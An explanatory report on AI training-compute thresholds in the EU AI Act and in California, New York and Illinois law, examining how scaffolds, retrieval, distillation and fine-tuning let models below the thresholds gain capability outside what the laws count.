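# Small AI models with scaffolds and the limits of training-compute thresholds

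## Compute thresholds, scaffolds and the avoidance argument

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and guarding it against theft. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26, and California legislators used the same figure. People rarely use a model without additional software, which gives it instructions, documents and tools and may let it attempt a problem many times. The laws' operation counts mostly exclude this software. According to the avoidance argument, a developer can therefore keep a model below the threshold and use the software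 to make up for the missing ability.

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that review departments' equipment requests, check them against budgets and reply to the managers. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, scored 97.3%. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model small enough to run on local hardware, scored 75.0% with the same generic software. The researchers then had another AI agent rewrite the software around the small model, giving it a fixed step-by-step plan, a shorter list of tools and a check that blocks duplicate messages. Without retraining, the small model's score rose to 98.3%, at 8% of the large model's cost.

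Yang and colleagues do not report the training compute of either model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is very probably above the European threshold and Gemma 4 26B is almost certainly below it. If so, two products that do this job equally well contain models subject to different legal duties. But across all seven tasks in the study, the small model averaged 80.2 with rewritten software, against 89.7 for the large one.

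### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

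For most language models a short formula gives a usable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The formula multiplies by six because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers the formula for some "dense" models, meaning models that use all their parameters on every token.

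For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24. For a model with 400 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it gives 3.6 × 10^25. The first row below is one of the Commission's examples.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
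| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | below (under 1% of the line) | below (under 0.1%) |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | below (63%) | below (6%) |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | above (3.6 times the line) | below (36%) |

The formula also supports the guess about Gemma 4 26B. A model with 26 billion parameters would need about 64 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the largest training set among the Commission's examples has 36 trillion. Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so its actual training compute should be lower still.

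The two larger rows closely match two real Meta models. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its model card, *llama-3.3-70b-instruct*, compares its scores with those of the older Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. The smaller model scores higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (77.0 against 73.8), and lower on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (68.9 against 73.3). So models on either side of 10^25 can have similar abilities even before anyone builds software around them.

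Near the threshold, the estimation method can determine which side a model falls on. The Commission also lets developers multiply chip-hours by chip speed and by the share of that speed the chips achieved. Meta reports 7.0 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.3. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its H100 example, those hours come to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. The two methods agree only if Meta's chips ran at about a quarter of their peak speed. Only the developer would know the true utilisation.

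### Why lawmakers chose this number

Lawmakers wanted a sign of capability that they could check easily. Training compute can serve as one because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as its developer trains it with more computation. Models that make fewer such errors tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can pose more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and researchers dispute how far regulators can rely on them. Heim and Koessler therefore defend the threshold only as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely.

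The practical advantages of compute thresholds are less disputed. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, because it knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, but nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million in 2024 and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, more than most universities and small firms can afford.

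Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate when a developer publishes nothing. The research group Epoch AI looks for undisclosed models above 10^25 FLOP partly by checking whether their test scores match those of the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. This works as long as scores and training compute rise together, but a small model that performed unusually well would look like a large one.

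### The model and the system around it

The thresholds apply to models rather than to the systems people use. Heim and Koessler note that regulators have no common definition of either term. They use "model" to mean the weights and source code, and "system" to mean everything beyond them, including calls to other models. In its model card for Llama 3.3, Meta tells developers to deploy the model as part of a larger system, not by itself.

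A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that turns a model into such a system. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, describe it as a procedure that leaves the model fixed, calls it repeatedly, keeps a record between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later questions. They also tried to train a model to keep the scaffold's benefit without using one. On competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 43.6% when a scaffold called it 85 times. A copy trained on transcripts of those runs, but answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the transcripts, closed the gap. In that experiment, the scaffold provided a gain that a developer could otherwise get only from a bigger model, which would add to the training compute counted under the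 law.

Retrieval means fetching text from an outside store, such as a company's files or the web, and adding it to the model's input. The model can then use facts that its weights do not contain. Adding a document to the store requires no training, so the model's training compute does not change.

Distillation changes the model itself. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student learns more per operation than it would from ordinary text. A joint article from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI (2025) divides the computation into training the student, training the teacher and producing the teacher's outputs. Training the teacher usually takes the most computation, and the Commission's guidelines let the student's developer leave it out of the count.

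Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand such attempts at one problem would still use less than a millionth of the model's training compute. But every new problem requires more inference compute, and across millions of users the total can exceed the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

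### Compute-equivalent gain

These techniques improve different things on different tests, which makes them hard to compare with one another or with a legal compute threshold. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The gain is C′ ÷ C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to get the same score.

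Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP answers 60% of the questions on a test, and 70% with a search tool. Suppose a model without the tool would need 10^25 FLOP to answer 70%. The gain from the tool is 10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^24), or 5. On that test, the model with the tool performs like a model at the European threshold, but its counted compute is a fifth of the threshold. The ratio between the 70-billion and 400-billion-parameter models in the table is 5.7. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, on the models of that time, gave gains of more than 5 on the tests where they helped.

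It is easy to read too much into this unit. A calculator may help as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute on arithmetic and not at all on translation, whereas extra training tends to help with nearly everything. Gains also don't simply multiply, because two techniques worth 5 each may fix the same mistakes and together give well under 25. Davidson and colleagues left open how much combining techniques could add and how the gains change as models grow.

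### Four premises

Legal writers have treated the gap as a loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, imagine a developer that owns Model A, which is below the line, and wants something better. It could train a new Model B past the line and accept the duties. Or it could improve Model A by means that the law does not count, or may not count. Their paper covers fine-tuning (further training on selected data), the reuse and expansion of existing models, and extra inference compute, and it names scaffolding as a subject for further work. Extended to scaffolds, the argument rests on four premises:

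1. The legal duty follows the training compute that the law counts.
2. A developer can gain the relevant capability outside that count.
3. Doing so costs the developer less than complying.
4. No other rule covers the resulting product.

All four premises have to be true of the same product, which is a demanding requirement. The budget agent, for example, fits the second premise for office work. But lawmakers set thresholds out of concern about large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a small model that matches a large one at routine paperwork may not match it at those tasks. The evidence on which models benefit from scaffolds is also mixed. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that elaborate scaffolds generally helped weaker models more than stronger ones on software repair tasks, which favours the argument. But Yang and colleagues found a limit at the bottom of the range.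 Gemma 4 26B gained 48.8 points on average from rewritten software, while the weaker Ministral 3 8B gained only 15.5.

The third premise depends on how costs are counted. Yang and colleagues spent up to $20 on each search for better software, a trivial sum, but they had to repeat the search for every task and model. Techniques that rely on repeated attempts can make each answer a hundred times more expensive. Much of the cost of evaluating a model, by contrast, does not grow with the number of questions users ask, so compliance might be cheaper for a developer with many customers. As for the fourth premise, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act's rules on uses such as hiring apply whatever the model's size.

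### Avoidance and efficiency

A capable model below the compute threshold is not in itself evidence that its developer tried to avoid the law. As training methods improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler call this "natural progress" and distinguish it from "active circumvention". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model in the table with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 17 months.

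Regulatory arbitrage, as the term is used here, requires intent. The developer must arrange the product to fall outside a rule while keeping what the rule was meant to cover. A product doesn't qualify if the developer would have built the same thing without the rule. Meta probably would have built Llama 3.3 anyway. In the announcement that the programmer Willison (2024) quotes, Meta advertised the model as cheap to run and small enough for a developer's own workstation, and it had already released the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with well over 10^25 floating-point operations. Yang and colleagues likewise wanted cheaper agents. Small models save money under any legal regime, so their popularity is weak evidence of intent to avoid regulation.

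If training has become more efficient, a regulator can revise the threshold from time to time, and the writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI accept that such updates could deal with progress in the main training run. Lowering the threshold is less effective against a developer that deliberately shifts capability from training to the scaffold, because that developer can shrink the model again and rely more on the scaffold. To cover that developer, lawmakers would have to change what they count or attach duties to the finished system.

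## Which computation the laws count

Four laws tie duties to training compute. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and statutes in California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, a figure that comes from the revoked Executive Order 14110. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override the state laws.

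The avoidance argument assumes that legal duties depend on the training compute that the law counts. This is nearly true in the three states, although the heaviest duties also depend on a company's revenue. The assumption needs more qualification in the EU, where the compute threshold only creates a presumption about something else.

### The European presumption

Articles 52 and 55 of the AI Act place the heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, the main test for that class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

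The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof and must fulfill the duties in the meantime. Pointing to good safeguards won't help, but the provider might succeed by arguing that the model is no longer among the most advanced. That argument gets stronger each year for a model slightly over 10^25, because the Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level.

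The capability test can also bring in models below the compute threshold. As Article 51(1) is worded, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would belong to the class if it matched the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate such a model itself. But the provider has no duty to notify anyone, so someone else would have to notice the model first.

The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if it exceeds a second threshold, 10^23 FLOP. Providers of such models have basic duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This threshold appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, but the Commission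 can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the figure that year.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

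### What "cumulative" includes

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially any that directly updates its weights. The rule covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well, although the recital does not name it. Providers may leave out the computation they used to train the separate models that score the attempts.

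When a provider trains on synthetic data, which is data generated by a model, it must count the operations used to generate that data unless the data is public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

Distillation shows how much these rules matter. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter teacher model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates one trillion tokens to train a 26-billion-parameter student model.

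| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | In the EU count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 3.6 × 10^25 | no |
| Writing the student's data | 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 | yes, unless the data are public |
| Training the student on it | 6 × (26 × 10^9) × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^23 | yes |

The counted total is 9.6 × 10^23, about a tenth of the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to about 3.7 × 10^25. Under the guidelines' wording, the provider could reduce the count further by publishing the trillion tokens. A provider that buys a teacher's outputs from another company may not know how large the teacher is, and would then have to estimate the second row.

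A provider that merges existing models, or starts training from existing weights, must add the computation that produced those weights to its own total. A company that cuts down a large model and retrains what remains must therefore include the large model's total. If it instead trains new weights on the large model's outputs, the count starts from zero.

The guidelines also let providers leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research, even when that research taught staff how to train more efficiently. Much of what makes small models good comes from such research. The estimate may be off by 30%, so a provider could still comply if it reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

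Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the guidelines tell providers to keep tracking training compute throughout a model's life, so later fine-tuning by the same provider can push a released model over the threshold. The Act counts computation used for training, not for answering users' questions, and the guidelines mention inference compute only where a model's outputs become training data. The guidelines mention tools once, where the Commission advises a provider that contests its classification to describe the model's "expected tool use" as evidence about its capabilities. The Commission therefore accepts that tools affect what a model can do, but tool use adds nothing to the compute total.

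### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, a share the Commission's *General FAQ* also gives. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

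The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would apply unequally to large and small models. The arithmetic is sensible, but the test assumes that a larger change in compute produces a larger change in behaviour. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and quickly changed their capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the compute.

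The test also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so the company does not become a provider under the indicative test, and the original provider is not responsible for other people's modifications. Apparently nobody has the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission intervenes. The same gap can arise for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission promises a case-by-case assessment, so it could still find that the modification made a significant change, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

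### One definition in three states

California's definition, as given by the California Department of Technology, covers a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Such a model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Counting integer operations stops a developer from lowering its total by switching number formats. The total covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

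This rule creates no rebuttable presumption. A model over the compute threshold is a "frontier model" and a model under it is not, regardless of how well it performs. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their exclusion among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

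New York made a similar retreat. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from one of these if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million would have bought roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The clause would thus have covered student models far below 10^26 because of the model they were distilled from, without adding the teacher's compute to their total.

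An amendment removed that clause. Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the earlier article with a new one. The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's and has no cost test or reference to distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final law adopts California's version. Some summaries of the amended law are out of date, including one in the National Law Review that still lists distilled models.

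Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same 10^26 figure and the same sentence on which computation counts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the signed act as substantially modelled on the other two.

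### The count, law by law

"Silent" in this table means that the counting provisions do not mention the item. The Illinois column follows the engrossed text.

| Computation | EU AI Act and guidelines | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning by the same developer | counts under the general rule | counts | counts | counts |
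| Generating synthetic data | counts unless the data are public | silent | silent | silent |
| Training the teacher in distillation | excluded | silent | silent (earlier clause repealed) | silent |
| Changes by a downstream company | separate test: more than a third of the original compute | no separate test | no separate test | no separate test |
| Inference compute after release | silent | silent | silent | silent |
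| Retrieval stores | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Tools | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Memory | silent | silent | silent | silent |

The state laws may still count computation they do not mention, and the most doubtful case is the computation used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating private training data and 8 × 10^25 training on them. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Under the state laws, the developer could argue that only the training run counts, which leaves it below 10^26. A regulator could reply that the developer used the whole amount to train the model, and the statutes offer little support for either reading.

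The developer has the stronger argument for excluding the teacher's compute, because the state definitions count the computation used to train the model in question, and the teacher is a different model. New York's legislative history supports that reading, since legislators wrote a special clause to cover distilled models and then removed it.

The laws' wording hardly matters for scaffolds, because building one takes too few operations to change whether a model crosses a threshold. This holds even though a lawyer might call a scaffold a "material modification", despite its leaving the weights unchanged. To make a document store searchable for retrieval, for example, a developer typically runs each document through a small model once. For a billion tokens and a model with one billion parameters, that takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or one five-millionth of the European threshold. Only inference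 compute could add up to a large figure, and nobody knows that figure when training ends.

The state laws define "deploy" to include making a frontier model available for combination with other software. They also exclude harm from such a combination if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further with a clause on covered models combined with other software. The provisions in the current laws apply only when a frontier model is involved, and none of them makes a smaller model count as a frontier model.

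### Duties for each model and duties for the company

Under the state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single frontier model. It becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so it cannot avoid that status by moving the training into a small subsidiary. A young company with little revenue could train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties. New York's original act had no revenue test for large developers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that adding one narrows the group with additional obligations.

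Some duties apply to the company. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents, and it must review the framework every year. It must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of its assessments of risks from using frontier models internally. New York also requires the company to renew a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, which Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a US state AI law.

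Other duties apply to individual models. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Incident reports also cover only frontier models. The deadline is 15 days in California, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten it to 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life.

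A company that has trained one frontier model remains covered by these laws when it releases a smaller one. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the definition sets no end date for that status. The Illinois bill uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates", so a company that has stopped training large models has slightly more room to argue that it is no longer covered.

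The smaller model itself may still fall outside the laws' requirements. Suppose a large developer has one model at 3 × 10^26 operations and releases another, from a fresh training run, at 3 × 10^25. The company would still need a framework, internal-risk summaries and audits, but the framework would only have to apply to its frontier models, and it would owe no transparency report for the new model. If the new model caused a serious incident, California and Illinois would encourage, but not require, a report. The definition of "catastrophic risk" also covers only risks from a frontier developer's frontier models, so fifty-one deaths caused by a model below the threshold would not meet it.

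The EU's systemic-risk duties, such as evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting, apply to the provider of a particular model. The EU has no equivalent of frontier-developer status and no revenue test. A provider may write one copyright policy for all its models and can reuse some risk-mitigation measures, but it must draw up documentation and a training-data summary for each model. The 3 × 10^25 model in the example would exceed the EU threshold, and the company would have the full set of duties if it sold the model there.

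A company's own distilled models are harder to classify. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops after a large pretraining run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. On that reading, a student that a company distils from its own covered model could inherit the duties. But the rule that excludes a teacher's compute suggests that a student can have its own compute total. The guidelines do not specify which applies. If an outside company distilled the same teacher, its student would not share the teacher's lifecycle, so two similar students could have different legal positions.

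### One product under four laws

A start-up might download an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP (about 56 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens), fine-tune it on two billion tokens of customer-service records, add retrieval, tools and memory, and sell the result as an agent. The fine-tuning would take about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/7,500 of the original training compute.

In the EU, the model counts as general-purpose, but its training compute is only half the systemic-risk threshold. Its original developer has the basic duties. If the licence is free and open-source, the developer needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. A licence that requires large users to seek separate permission does not qualify. The start-up's own training compute is far below the level set by the one-third test. To reach that level, it would have to train on about five trillion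 tokens, and even then it would have only the basic duties, limited to its own changes. The start-up could also become the model's provider if the original developer had released the model only outside the EU and had clearly ruled out its use in the EU.

The start-up is still the provider of an AI system, so the Act's separate rules for systems apply to the agent depending on how it is used. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

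In California, New York and Illinois, the model is at 5% of the threshold, so neither company becomes a frontier developer through this product or owes a transparency or incident report for it. If the original developer has also trained a frontier model, it keeps its company-wide duties, but they do not extend to this model. New York's repealed distillation clause would probably have made no difference, even if the model had been distilled from a frontier model, because its training cost about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, below the $5 million floor.

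A larger base model would change the original developer's position much more than the start-up's. If the base had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, its developer would have systemic-risk duties in the EU and would have to publish at least a transparency report in each state. For the start-up, the EU fine-tuning threshold would rise to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required compute to train the model, and the start-up used almost none of it. The Illinois definition is shorter but most naturally means the same. The start-up could therefore sell an agent built on a frontier model without taking on any of the duties that these laws attach to training one.

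## Distillation and later training of small models

Distillation gives a small model some of the ability of another model that has already been trained. Fine-tuning, model expansion and reinforcement learning get much more ability out of each of the developer's own operations than some other kinds of training do. Legal writers cite estimates of how much compute these methods save, but the estimates rest on different kinds of evidence, some much weaker than others.

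### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student is trained on the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Unlike ordinary text, these probabilities show which wrong answers are nearly right. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide these probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to train the student to reproduce the teacher's written answers. The answers can include the teacher's intermediate reasoning, called a trace. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with showing how well this works. DeepSeek generated traces with its large R1 model and fine-tuned several existing small models on them.

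The experiment in *Imprinting* (2026) shows the steps in detail:

1. The researchers gave several teacher models 16,364 science and technology questions from two collections. Each teacher wrote four responses to every question in one collection and one response to every question in the other, with reasoning and a final answer.
2. They checked the answers against an official key or, where answers were less uniform, had a separate model compare them with a reference. They kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took each teacher's first correct response.
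3. They trained each student on the responses of one teacher.

The researchers made one teacher more accepting of harm and another more averse to it. The filtered data contained no harmful requests or refusals, yet distillation could still shift the students' behaviour. A filter for correct answers therefore doesn't fully control what a student learns.

### Where the teacher's compute goes

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the total cost of distilling from a teacher's probabilities. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token, it becomes:

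total compute ≈ (6 × S × d) + a × (2 × T × d) + b × (6 × T × D)

S and T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher. The student trains on d tokens, and the teacher trained on D. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, generate the teacher's outputs and train the teacher. The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's compute the developer counts toward this student. If the teacher already exists, b is 0. If the developer has also stored the outputs from an earlier project, a is 0 too.

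The European Commission's counting rules roughly correspond to a = 1 and b = 0, except that a = 0 if the teacher's text is public. The middle term can be substantial. In the joint article with Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured how well the models predicted text. When they counted the teacher's training compute toward a single student, ordinary training always gave a better student for the same total compute. Distillation did better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute budget that rose with the student's size. Distillation thus doesn't reduce the total compute behind a single student, but it spreads the compute used to train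 one teacher over many students and other uses. A law that sets b to 0 leaves the teacher's compute out of every student's total.

A developer can't always improve a student by choosing a stronger teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that students eventually got worse as their teachers improved, because the teachers' predictions became too hard to imitate. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites similar findings for reasoning traces. A weak teacher can also help. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports small gains from a teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters, far below any legal threshold. The student's predictions improved by 1.6% on text unlike its training data, and its accuracy on practical tests rose by 0.7%, though its predictions on text like its training data got 0.3% worse.

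The uncounted research behind small models can also be expensive. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines companies including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and reports that most of their R&D compute spending went to work other than the final runs.

### The tenfold estimate

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times. They include distillation and two methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained agent guides a new one, which may go on to surpass it. In "reincarnation", a developer uses an earlier agent to speed up the training of the next. The estimate draws on these results:

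| Model or method | What the researchers compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | compute, against ChatGPT | 10 times less |
| TinyBERT | size, against its teacher | 7.5 times smaller |
| DistilBERT | size, against its teacher | 40% smaller |
| MiniMA | compute, against its teacher | 50 times less |
| MiniLLM | compute to match an undistilled model's performance | 60% less |
| Kickstarting | training steps to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.6 times fewer |
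| Reincarnation | compute to match an earlier agent | 10 to 15 times less |
| Reincarnation | compute to surpass an earlier agent | 2 to 5 times less |

Most of the language-model rows do not measure how much compute distillation saves at equal performance. A student ten times smaller than its teacher saves compute in the relevant sense only if it performs as well, and the paper assumes comparable performance when it converts size into compute. DistilBERT shows how much the choice of measure matters. It is only 40% smaller than its teacher, but according to Epoch AI it kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT and its teacher are both tiny by current standards.

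Among the language-model results, only the MiniLLM comparison holds performance constant. Its 60% reduction in compute is a 2.5-fold saving. With that saving, a student model with a counted total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would match the ability of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. With a tenfold saving, it would match one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings, so the tenfold figure is better read as an upper estimate than as a typical one.

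They also describe an "incognito" teacher. A developer trains a model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student below the threshold. Its success depends on whether regulators look for unreleased models. The strategy has since become less attractive in California and New York, where training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

### What students do not learn

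Distilled models look best on the tasks their developers trained them for, and even then the gain depends on how hard the task is. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning traces from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone gave only 3.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the model trained on traces scored only 12% to 16%, and training without traces gave 11%.

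The results on untargeted tasks are mixed. *Stratos* (2025) reports that students distilled for mathematics also improved on problems from AIME, an American competition that the distillation had not used. But students with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters still missed the researchers' accuracy target after distillation. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter student with its teacher on 44 tasks outside the student's training distribution. The teacher succeeded on 20, while the student succeeded on 9 in one attempt and 11 in another, or 14 if either attempt counted. The researchers had used only 37 teacher traces, so a larger set might have narrowed the gap. Longer traces did not necessarily help. On 18 difficult tasks, the student scored 44% with reasoning capped at 1,500 characters and 17% with a cap of 3,000.

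Factual knowledge seems to transfer less easily than reasoning. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with an artificial task. The facts were random tables that turn pairs of digits into other digits, which a model could learn only by memorising. The skill was combining seven lookups in the right order. They taught a student 20 tables and simple chains of lookups, then trained copies of it as teachers on five more tables, on branching sequences, or on both.

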